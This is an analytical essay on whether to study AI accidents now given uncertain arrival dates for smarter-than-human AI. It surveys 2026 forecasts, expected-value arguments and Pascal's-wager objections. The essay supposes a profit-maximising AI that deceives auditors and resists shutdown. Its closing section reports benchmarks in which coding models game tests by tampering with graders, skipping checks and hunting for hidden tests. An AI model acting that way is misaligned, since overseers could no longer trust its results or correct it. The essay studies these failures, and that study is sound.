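# Whether to Study AI Accidents Now When the Arrival of Smarter-than-Human AI Is Uncertain

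## What is being decided, and how uncertain are the dates?

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. It covers systems already in use and systems that do not exist yet, especially AI that would outperform the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody knows when such AI will arrive, and well-informed estimates range from next year to the next century. By 2015, people were making a case for working on the accidents it could cause that did not depend on when it would arrive. They argued that the stakes are high, that useful technical research can start already, and that much would be lost by waiting.

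A researcher, a funder or a government can work on preventing accidents from smarter-than-human AI now, wait until the systems or their arrival date are clearer, or leave the problem alone. Starting now makes sense if the work will still apply to the systems that companies eventually build. Waiting makes sense if later work would be much better and there is still time to do it. Leaving the problem alone makes sense if the AI never arrives or turns out to be harmless, or if other people will deal with the problem anyway. A doctoral student commits to a choice for perhaps five years, while a government can start a small programme and change its size with every budget, so the same forecast can reasonably lead them to different choices.

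### The terms

An AI accident is serious harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it. For example, a software agent told to clear space on a hospital's servers might delete patient records. If a criminal used the same agent to destroy them for ransom, that would be misuse, and stopping it is largely a matter of security and policing.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If developers train a coding system by rewarding it whenever its programs pass a set of tests, it might learn to edit the tests instead of writing correct programs. That would be a small failure of alignment. An aligned system can also cause accidents through incompetence.

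Smarter-than-human AI means AI that surpasses the best people at nearly all intellectual work, including science and engineering. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it does only one thing. Forecasters more often use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition, or transformative AI, which means AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress.

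A timeline is a forecast of when AI of a stated capability will arrive, and the useful ones give probabilities for different years. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of existing by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has a scale that starts at "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and goes on to "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, up to creating new scientific theories. Legg expects three to six years between the two, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Superintelligence comes later on the scale, so this would be a fairly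 gradual takeoff, whereas a fast one would take months.

Runaway self-improvement, also called an intelligence explosion or "foom", is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who doubts that it is near, explained the most discussed current version to Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). In this version, the supply of computer chips stays fixed and the supply of real-world data stays roughly fixed. Better AI systems use these chips and data more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better systems, and the loop makes a lot of progress before it stops. The result might be ten years of progress in six months.

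*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims that are often held together: that AI will soon automate most AI research and so speed it up, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond any human, and that the world will change radically very soon afterwards. Each claim combines a direction with a speed, so a person can accept all three directions and still think every speed is wrong.

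### The forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts some of the earliest dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The biggest influence on these forecasts was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

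The founders of Google DeepMind give dates almost as early. In mid-September Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He thought it premature to declare that AGI had already been achieved, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, said in October that AGI could be two to three years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) compares this with his earlier estimates of five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026. Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take the matter seriously, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact year.

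*Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Hassabis's demanding definition from January, which requires all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the ability to come up with something like general relativity, as well as physical skill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's forecasts, shares that definition and expects no such system this decade.

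Other forecasters still expect to wait decades, or nearly that long. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports a median of 2050 for AGI from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and "superforecasters" (people with the best records in forecasting tournaments). The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecast in November. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on catastrophic risk, is hard to place in either camp. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but the range he finds credible runs from three years to a century away.

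| Forecaster, 2026 | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg, September | An agent that handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 50% by 2028 |
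| Demis Hassabis, October | A system with all human cognitive capabilities | Two to three years |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
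| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May | AI that beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

The forecasts in the last column differ partly because the definitions in the middle column differ. Legg's minimal AGI is a much lower bar than Hassabis's AGI, and only the panel's definition limits cost. Some forecasts don't define AGI. Lee points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so nobody will be able to score the prediction a year from now.

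A bigger gap separates forecasts of what AI can do from forecasts of what it will do to the world. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, often presented as the leading voice for long timelines, was talking about adoption when he told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that AI's large effects will take decades to arrive, not months or years. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan divides the process into better models, then products, then early use, and finally the reorganisation of work around the technology, which is the slow stage. Factory owners who simply swapped a steam engine for an electric generator gained little, and it took about 40 years to redesign factories around electric power. Narayanan makes an exception for a discontinuity such as self-improving AI. Alexander also expects adoption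 to lag, estimating that even once AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, there is only an even chance that it will be doing half of them within ten years.

The earlier of these two dates usually matters more for accidents. A developer could run a dangerous system internally while most offices still work as before. So someone can agree with Narayanan about the economy and still think there is little time left for safety research.

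### How to read a spread of years

A median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It is often not very informative alone, because it doesn't show how the probability is spread. Ord's median is 2038. An 80% interval leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end, so Ord's forecast gives transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving before 2029, 40% between then and 2038, another 40% over the following nine decades, and 10% after that. Half the probability falls within about twelve years, while the rest is spread over generations. Most people who hear "2038" will picture something like 2036 to 2040, a window that holds only a small part of the probability.

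The most likely single year can mislead even more. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, published a distribution earlier in 2026 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, yet gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divided it up by American presidential terms and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. An official who planned only for the likeliest term would have been planning for something with a 65% chance of being wrong. (Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates.)

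A decision usually depends on the chance that AI arrives before the work is finished. For a research project that starts now and ends in 2031, that is the chance of arrival within five years. Ord puts it at about one in five for transformative AI. Linear interpolation between Alexander's dates gives nearly 40% for AI that can do most knowledge work, a somewhat lower bar. The median dates of 2038 and 2034 don't show these probabilities.

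A forecast of this kind also changes as time passes, even without other new evidence. Suppose 2027 ends without the AI that Alexander describes. He had put a 25% chance on its arriving by then, so the remaining 75% has to be scaled up to 100%. The chance of arrival by 2034 drops from a half to a third, and the median moves to about 2040. The new median follows arithmetically from his original forecast, though it may look as if he is pushing back the date after a failed prediction.

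Medians can also exaggerate disagreement. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. But when Patel asked both for the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, Erdil said around 20% and Kokotajlo said above 50%. That difference matters a good deal for whether to halt development now, but much less for whether to do any safety research, since few people would ignore a 20% chance of something this large.

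The curves themselves don't deserve much trust on their record so far, even though the forecasters are careful and publish their working. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed its modelled date for superintelligence back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. By April, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The jump to 2027 came in November. Less than three months before that jump, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate now implied at under 4%.

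AI progress has mostly come faster than forecasters expected. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that the community estimate for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2049 in 2021, 2037 a year later and 2033 the year after that. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, though AI experts had too. Only company leaders had overestimated it, and only slightly. Given who sits on the panel, this is some reason to move its 2050 estimate earlier. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because 18 months of progress on particular capabilities may be a poor guide to how long the last and hardest ones will take.

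### What "long" used to mean

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, noticed that "short" and "long" timelines to advanced AI now refer to earlier dates than they used to. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought that extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, and wanted to start preparing for that reason. People with "long" timelines saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, found that the forecasts of both industry leaders and traditional sceptics fell between three and twenty years. A "long" timeline now usually means 10 to 20 years, which used to count as short. To show how much justification short timelines once needed, she cites a 2016 post that used 8,500 words to defend a better than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

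The late-2026 figures mostly support her claim. Erdil's 2040 is 14 years away and Ord's 2038 is 12. But the forecasting panel's 2050 falls outside her window, as do the upper tails of nearly everyone's distributions. The sceptics' forecasts still include the old long timelines, but now at the edge rather than in the middle.

In 2015, advocates of studying AI accidents early had to persuade people that smarter-than-human AI might arrive within their working lives at all. Now many of the sceptics' own median estimates fall within the career of someone starting a doctorate, and the view that it is too early to think about the problem has become hard to defend. The shift in dates also leaves less time for research than the advocates were counting on. Research that might have had twenty years to mature when they first made the case may now have one year left, or it may have twenty-five.

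## What is the argument for starting before the date is known?

The case for starting now has to persuade people who cannot tell whether smarter-than-human AI is one year away or twenty-five. Its supporters have usually presented it as a short list of premises. Two of these lists, one from a research institute and one from a blogger, reach similar conclusions but treat dates very differently.

### MIRI's four claims

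The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on making smarter-than-human AI safe. The case in MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* assumes little about how anyone will build or use future AI systems, and rests on four claims:

1. The objectives that people give to advanced AI systems probably won't exactly match what they want. Teaching a system every detail of human values would take an enormous effort over several generations, so developers will have to use approximations.
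2. A system whose objective leaves out part of what people want will probably end up with incentives that conflict catastrophically with the rest.
3. AI systems can become much more intelligent than humans, probably by enough to win almost any conflict with them.
4. It is hard to predict when smarter-than-human AI will arrive: "it could be 15 years away, or 150 years". Progress will also probably speed up as AI approaches human ability, leaving little time to change the direction of research.

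To see how the first two claims fit together, suppose a company tells a very capable system to maximise its reported profits. Reported profit only approximates what the owners want, and the system might be able to raise it by fraud. The system would then have a reason to mislead the auditors and to stop anyone from switching it off, because being caught or shut down would lower the figure. Auditors can usually deal with a weak system that behaves like this, but according to the third claim, they might be unable to deal with a strong one.

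MIRI concludes that people should prioritise early research on alignment, "if we can find relevant research problems to study". Even if all four claims are true, early research could still be a waste of time if nobody can yet find a problem whose solution would carry over to the systems that companies eventually build. MIRI believed that it had found such problems, but the four claims don't support that belief.

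The fourth claim also combines two ideas. The first, that the date is hard to predict, isn't enough to justify starting now. If smarter-than-human AI might be 150 years away, a funder could reasonably wait, watch for signs of it, and start paying for research when it seemed to be about twenty years off, provided that AI progressed steadily and people could see it coming. MIRI rejects this plan because of the second idea, that progress will speed up near human level.

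The most obvious reason to expect such a speed-up is that AI systems will start doing AI research, which is how self-improvement would begin. So MIRI's argument depends more on self-improvement than it seems to, though it doesn't require a runaway loop. The speed-up only has to make the warning period shorter than the time the safety research takes. That might also happen through ordinary investment, if companies spend much more once their systems become useful.

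Warning could also be short because forecasts are bad. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that the uncertainty about dates is very unlikely to go away until the events are upon us, when we will have time for only the most hurried responses. The AI Futures Project's sudden jump to 2027 supports him. A funder waiting for twenty years' notice might get only one year's, even if the technology had progressed at a constant rate. This seems a better reason not to wait than MIRI's, since it doesn't depend on what happens when AI is near human level.

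MIRI's range of dates has narrowed a great deal. In *The Problem* (2025), it was uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. Anyone who agrees doesn't need the older argument, which also covers dates as far as 150 years away, but it is still useful for people who expect later dates.

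### Alexander's five premises

In 2015 Scott Alexander gave a short version of the argument and stated how confident he was in each premise.

| Premise | Alexander's confidence |
|---|---|
| If humanity doesn't destroy itself first, it will eventually create human-level AI | Over 95% |
| If it creates human-level AI, progress will continue and eventually reach AI far above human level | Over 95% |
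| AI far above human level will eventually overpower humanity so completely that our survival depends on its goals being aligned with ours | Over 95% |
| Useful research now can improve the chances of getting alignment right | About 50% |
| Given that such research is possible, people should probably start, because it is unwise to leave it until the need is clear and present | About 50% |

If each of Alexander's figures is conditional on the premises before it, the chance that all five premises of his case are true is about 21% (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5). The first three figures are minimums, so the chance could be as high as 25%.

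The 21% is roughly the chance that early work turns out to have mattered, not the chance of a catastrophe or the chance that starting is a good decision. People often pay for things that have a one-in-five chance of mattering if they are cheap and the stakes are high. Early safety research was cheap. Alexander pointed out that Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one boxing match as the world had ever spent on AI risk.

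The last premise is awkward because it is a claim about what people should do. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that later researchers would manage fine without early work. That person might still be certain that people should start early, because a little wasted effort is much less bad than a delay that could be catastrophic. Alexander's 50% makes more sense as the chance that an early start would make a real difference.

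Nearly all of his doubt, and nearly all of his readers' disagreement, was about the last two premises. He supported them with three sample research problems and several reasons not to leave the work to later generations. If those two premises fail, near-certainty about the first three isn't enough to justify starting now, since people can be sure a danger is coming and still have nothing useful to do about it yet.

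Alexander's list has no dates in it. The word "eventually" appears in each of the first three premises, so he could be very confident in them without having any idea in which century they would come true. The list also omits a reason to think that alignment won't happen by default, which MIRI's first two claims supply. If developers got alignment right without trying, research on it would be unnecessary even if our survival depended on alignment.

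### Adding up the dates

A prediction that smarter-than-human AI will arrive eventually is too vague for deciding whether to start this year. The value of starting depends on when it arrives, and since nobody knows when that will be, anyone deciding has to consider all the plausible dates.

The usual way to do this is to calculate an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. *Pascal's Wager*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a game that costs a dollar to play and pays three dollars if a coin lands heads. The player gains two dollars half the time and loses one dollar the other half, so playing is worth 50 cents on average.

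For early safety research, the outcomes are arrival dates:

Value of starting now = the sum, over all dates, of (probability that AI arrives then) × (stakes if it does) × (how much work done now lowers the risk if it does)

The last factor is how much the work lowers the chance of a catastrophic accident. The reduction is small if smarter-than-human AI arrives very early, because researchers won't have finished. It is also small if the AI arrives very late, because the technology will have changed or later researchers would have found the same results anyway.

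All the numbers in this example are invented. A ten-year research programme starts today, and 100 million lives are at stake whenever smarter-than-human AI arrives. That is far fewer than would die in the extinction that many advocates have in mind.

| AI arrives in | Probability | Lives at stake | Reduction in risk from the programme | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 100 million | 0.2 percentage points | 20,000 |
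| 25 years | 40% | 100 million | 1 percentage point | 400,000 |
| 100 years | 50% | 100 million | 0.1 percentage points | 50,000 |
| Total | 100% | | | 470,000 |

If someone thinks AI within five years is impossible and moves that 10% to the hundred-year row, the total falls only from 470,000 to 460,000. Most of the programme's value comes from the middle row, so the case for it doesn't depend on a short timeline.

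The argument does require some probability that AI will arrive while the work is still useful. If someone gives AI in 25 years a 1% chance and puts the other 99% five centuries away, when the programme will have no effect, the total is 10,000. The programme might still be worth paying for, but it would be about a fiftieth as valuable as before, and many other projects would look better.

The case can also fail even if the probabilities in the table are right. Suppose that in ten years companies switch to a completely different kind of AI and the programme's results no longer apply. Only the five-year row is left, and the total is 20,000. Distant dates are a problem because results may stop applying before they are needed. A result as durable as a mathematical theorem would still be true in five centuries, although people would have had five centuries to find it for themselves.

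The comparison so far has been with doing nothing, but Alexander's fifth premise is about waiting. Suppose the same researchers could start in ten years instead. If AI came in five years, they would have done nothing. If it came in 25, they would lower the risk by 0.8 percentage points instead of 1, and if it came in 100, the two programmes would be equally good. Starting now would then save 100,000 more lives than waiting, far fewer than the 470,000 it would save compared with doing nothing. But if better knowledge allowed the later programme to lower the risk by 1.2 points in the 25-year case, waiting would save 60,000 more lives than starting now. The decision can therefore be reversed by a small change in the later programme's assumed effect, which nobody knows how to measure.

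Ord reasoned in a similar way about his own work. He used to think there wasn't enough time to write another book on catastrophic risk, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he thinks there is only about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so the danger of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth. He now thinks he gave that danger too much weight.

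He is just as critical of people who use the uncertainty to choose whichever date suits them. In the Forethought essay he compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because experts also find it credible that it won't. In the invented example, the five-year row hardly mattered because a ten-year programme does little good in five years. For measures that work quickly, such as stricter controls on systems companies already run, that row could matter most.

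### What if strong AI is very unlikely before the year 3000?

A reader of Alexander's argument described someone who is 99% sure humanity will destroy itself before building strong AI, and who gives strong AI less than a 1% chance of arriving before the year 3000. Such a person would seem to have no reason to worry about AI now.

That's right, and it exposes a gap in the five premises. The first premise begins with "if humanity doesn't destroy itself", so this person could accept all five as confidently as Alexander does. Multiplying by the 1% chance of surviving that long turns one chance in five into about one in five hundred, and most of that remaining chance is so far in the future that today's research probably won't help. Someone with these beliefs should work on preventing nuclear war or engineered pandemics instead.

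But these beliefs are very hard to justify. Giving strong AI less than a 1% chance before 3000 means being more than 99% sure that nobody will build it in almost a thousand years, either because the problem is too hard or because there is nobody left to try. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's cautious panel had a median of 2050, and a person can think the panel is badly wrong without being 99% sure of it.

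A more serious doubt is whether smarter-than-human AI will arrive in the next decade or two. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) tries to assume as little as possible. He argues that urgent investigation and precautions are justified if there is a 1% chance that we will develop technology within a decade that humanity might not survive. He doesn't assume a sudden jump in capabilities, since people could also lose control of their future gradually.

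A commenter called fergusq replied that even 1% is too high. Fergusq argued that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for any particular one is tiny unless there is good evidence. Fergusq didn't count progress in language models as evidence because the models lack abilities that general intelligence would need. The commenter also pointed out that people have been excited too early before. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do, and the first general-purpose electronic computer was another hundred years away.

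Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a period like this one, when AI has just made surprising progress and some experts expect more, than in a period chosen at random. He accepted that Lovelace's contemporaries could have made the same argument. They would have been right to think that rapid progress was unusually likely in their time, even if there was a 99% chance that they would soon get stuck.

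Chappell's argument seems stronger. The story of Lovelace is a good reason to doubt anyone who is confident that AI will come soon, but it doesn't refute someone who gives it a 1% chance, since predictions with that chance should fail 99 times in 100. The computer also did arrive eventually, so someone in 1843 who was 99% sure that nobody would build one in the next thousand years would have been badly wrong.

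In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell writes that he could easily imagine someone persuading him to lower his estimate of the risk from 1% to 0.1%, but not persuading him that there is nothing to worry about. That difference may not affect whether to pay some attention to AI safety, but it matters a lot to a funder with a limited budget, because the expected value of the work falls by 90%.

### Is it a Pascal's wager?

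In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God even if they think God's existence is unlikely, because believers could gain eternal happiness and can lose only a finite amount. In an expected-value calculation, an infinite reward outweighs everything else, however small its probability. Critics of AI safety often say that it relies on the same trick.

The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow made this charge after debating Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of deep learning, in Montreal. Bengio had insisted that the mere possibility that superhuman AI could do terrible things made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow (2026), in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, objects that there is no way to know when you've lost such a bet. By his count, people have already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to create superhuman AI without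 success, and its promoters can always say it needs a few trillion more.

But that money went into building AI, and Bengio was arguing for precautions. If Doctorow is right that it's wasted, investors have a reason to stop, but precautions may still be worthwhile while the investment continues. His question about losing has an answer for safety research. If AI progress stalls for long enough, the probabilities shift to later dates, the expected value of working now falls, and other work eventually becomes more valuable. Pascal's calculation can't change like this, because halving the probability of an infinite reward leaves its expected value infinite.

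Doctorow's real disagreement with Bengio is about how likely current techniques are to lead to intelligence. He doesn't think they will, and he worries much more about what AI companies are doing to workers and the economy today. If he is right about the techniques, those would be good reasons to work on something else.

High stakes alone don't make an argument a Pascal's wager. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in 2009 that a large payoff doesn't imply a small probability, or that other possibilities will cancel it out (*[SEQ RERUN] The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* summarizes his argument). Pascal's wager does have both problems. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* explains that many religions threaten each other's believers with hell, and that people reason very badly about probabilities as small as one in a billion. The author puts the chance of AI causing human extinction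 within ten years at "maybe 1%", and points out that this is an ordinary probability, roughly the chance that a person has red hair.

This reply is incomplete because it's about the wrong probability. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) adapts the wager in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous benefit in return. In this variant, God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and the stranger offers to fix the toss. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should still keep your wallet because paying will almost certainly make no difference. AI safety work should likewise be judged by the chance that it averts a catastrophe, and that chance could be tiny even if a catastrophe is likely.

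Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, had already estimated that chance, with numbers that someone in the field might believe:

- There is a 10% chance that humanity will create superintelligence within 100 years.
- Working harder and earlier gives a 30% chance of solving the safety problem.
- A team of five, working on it for their whole careers, provides 1% of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points.

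Multiplying the 10% by the 0.3 points gives the team a 0.03% chance of making the difference, or 0.006% (about one in 17,000) for each person. That is a small chance for a whole career, but people take much smaller ones seriously. Airlines train every pilot to deal with engine failures, which cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million.

Most forecasters now put the chance of smarter-than-human AI arriving in the next century far above Wiblin's 10%. But he also assumed that five people would add 20% to the work then under way, which implies a field of about 25 people. The field is now much larger, so one more researcher probably adds a much smaller share.

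One reply to Thornley's post noted that if thousands of people each make a tiny difference that adds up to a large one, it would be absurd for all of them to refuse to contribute because each contribution is tiny. A government deciding on a whole research programme has even less reason to worry about the size of each contribution, because it should consider the effect of the programme rather than that of one employee.

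One version of the argument does deserve the comparison with Pascal. It counts all the people who might live in the future if humanity survives, perhaps trillions of trillions, and concludes that even a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than anything else. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, describes a mugger who uses this kind of reasoning to exploit someone who always maximises expected value. A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* adds that the enormous future population is the improbable part, and that a high risk of extinction makes it even less probable. The critics are right about this version, and advocates would do better to drop it. They don't need it, because the programme in the invented example above still looked valuable with only 100 million lives at stake, about one in eighty of the people alive today.

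Estimates of speculative projects tend to be too high because people choose the projects that look best to them, and a project can look best because they have greatly overestimated it. The less evidence there is, the larger these mistakes can be. Wiblin's 30% and 1% don't rest on any data, so this is a reason to lower them, perhaps by a lot. Wiblin thought it completely reasonable to call his numbers far too optimistic, to doubt that anyone can tell whether today's work helps or harms, or to think it would be better to wait. He wanted critics to argue those points with evidence instead of calling the argument a mugging.

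## Was there useful research to do early?

In 2015 Alexander gave only about a 50% chance to the premise that research could already improve the odds of getting alignment right. A few researchers did start early, on several kinds of problem, and the language models of 2026 are capable enough to show which of those problems were real. This is only a partial test of the premise, because the researchers mostly had more powerful systems in mind.

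### Turing's punch cards

Some readers told Alexander that there was no point in working on AI safety yet. They compared it to trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945, when Alan Turing might have told people to lock their punch cards in a box, away from German spies. They argued that safety research from 2015 might look just as quaint to the people who eventually need it.

Alexander replied that the early task was to work out what kinds of problem there would be, especially problems that affect broad classes of minds, such as everything that learns from rewards. Engineers could then begin with the basic questions already answered. He said nobody was proposing to write a conscience in 2015 and install it in an AI in 2075. He pointed out that physicists already know the main obstacle to a faster-than-light ship, though nobody can build a ship that travels at even half the speed of light.

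The history of computing partly supports both sides. In 1936 Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, and similar reasoning later showed that no virus scanner can be perfect. These limits apply to every computer built since, so they are the kind of result Alexander was hoping for. But they don't help anyone secure a particular machine. Most break-ins exploit mistakes in particular software, stolen passwords or careless users, and nobody could have studied those in 1945, before the software and its users existed.

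### Alexander's three examples

Alexander gave three examples of problems that people could usefully study in 2015: tiny chances of enormous payoffs, literal-minded obedience, and wireheading.

An AI that always maximised expected value would be vulnerable to the mugger described earlier. Anyone could control it by threatening a large enough punishment, even one they couldn't carry out. People mostly ignore such threats, though they can't fully explain why, and Alexander wanted researchers to turn whatever protects us into a rule that a computer could follow. This hasn't mattered so far, because today's language models don't choose actions by multiplying explicit probabilities by explicit payoffs. A solution would also have no obvious place in their training. Philosophers had already worked on the puzzle for about 345 years and would have continued anyway.

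The worry about obedience was that an AI might do what people say instead of what they mean. If told to end world hunger, it might kill everyone who is hungry. Alexander saw that, to avoid this, an AI would have to understand what people mean and have the goal of acting on it. The understanding came largely as a by-product of training language models on huge amounts of human writing, which companies would have done without any safety research. Getting a system to act on what it understands is still a problem.

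Wireheading has turned out to be the most relevant of the three. The word comes from people with electrodes in the reward centres of their brains, some of whom pressed the button that activated them thousands of times an hour and lost interest in everything else. Alexander argued that AI trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for success, has the same weakness. The system can get more reward by interfering with the reward mechanism than by doing its job. Researchers now mostly study a broader problem called reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task.

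Alexander also predicted that an AI as clever as a dog would not learn to hack its own reward mechanism, that even a human-level one might not be able to, and that a superintelligence would. This was one of his main reasons for starting research early, because if weak systems behave well and only very powerful ones go wrong, later researchers who rely on testing will be falsely reassured.

Programs far less clever than a dog had already provided evidence against this forecast, some of it in his own essay. He recalled an evolutionary algorithm, a program that generates code semi-randomly and breeds the best attempts, which produced code that set its own score to an absurdly high number. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) described a similar case from 2002. An algorithm meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces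 a regular signal, instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

### Models that cheat on tests

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train models to write software, usually basing the reward on automated tests. These models hack their rewards often enough for researchers to measure the behavior.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step tasks that required software tools. The tasks left room for shortcuts, such as skipping a check, inferring the answer from nearby information, or tampering with the functions that evaluated the model's work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a shortcut, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took one 13.9% of the time. A comparison model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning did so only 0.6% of the time, which suggests that this kind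 of training is a large part of the cause. In 72% of the cases where a model took a shortcut, its written reasoning included an explicit rationale, often treating the shortcut as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

Simple changes to the test environment cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models did no worse at the tasks. This is encouraging, but closing loopholes is ordinary engineering and draws little on what people wrote about wireheading in 2015.

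Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the problem differently, using 30 programming tasks that ranged from a small program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel. For each task, the AI agent received a written specification and visible tests that checked each feature separately. The researchers kept back other tests, which used the same features in combination, as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

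This appears to be the opposite of what Alexander predicted, but the gap is an imperfect measure of cheating. A weak programmer who honestly tries to build the whole system may also get each feature to work alone but fail to make them work together, so part of the smaller models' larger gap could be due to incompetence.

Other evidence is harder to explain that way. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models hard problems they had not seen before, in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for it. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, and some went on to search the file system for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests. Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments where answers did leak, and that it isn't a sign of intelligence. If so, Alexander was wrong to assume that a system must be clever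 enough to invent reward hacking, since training can teach it to a fairly limited system.

Looking for a leaked answer is less drastic than rewriting one's own reward, and someone could defend the forecast on that basis. But tampering with the code that grades the work, as Thaman's tasks allowed, comes very close to rewriting the reward. It would also be hard to argue that all these models were above human level. Some program better than most people, but a model like R1-Zero was far from surpassing the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

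The forecast was wrong, which is mostly good news. The failure appears in systems still weak enough to study, so relying on later testing is less dangerous than Alexander feared.

A weaker version of his worry still applies, though. In Gui's study, the attempts to find the answer were concentrated on the hardest problems. Thaman found that models with almost no reward hacking on the standard tasks did more of it on harder versions. All three commercial coding agents tested on the *EvilGenie* benchmark (2025) cheated at least occasionally. *EvilGenie* reports that the rate fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but its results don't rule out that the cheating had only moved to harder tasks. A developer might therefore find no cheating on any task that people can check, even though its model still cheats on tasks that they can't.

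### MIRI's agenda

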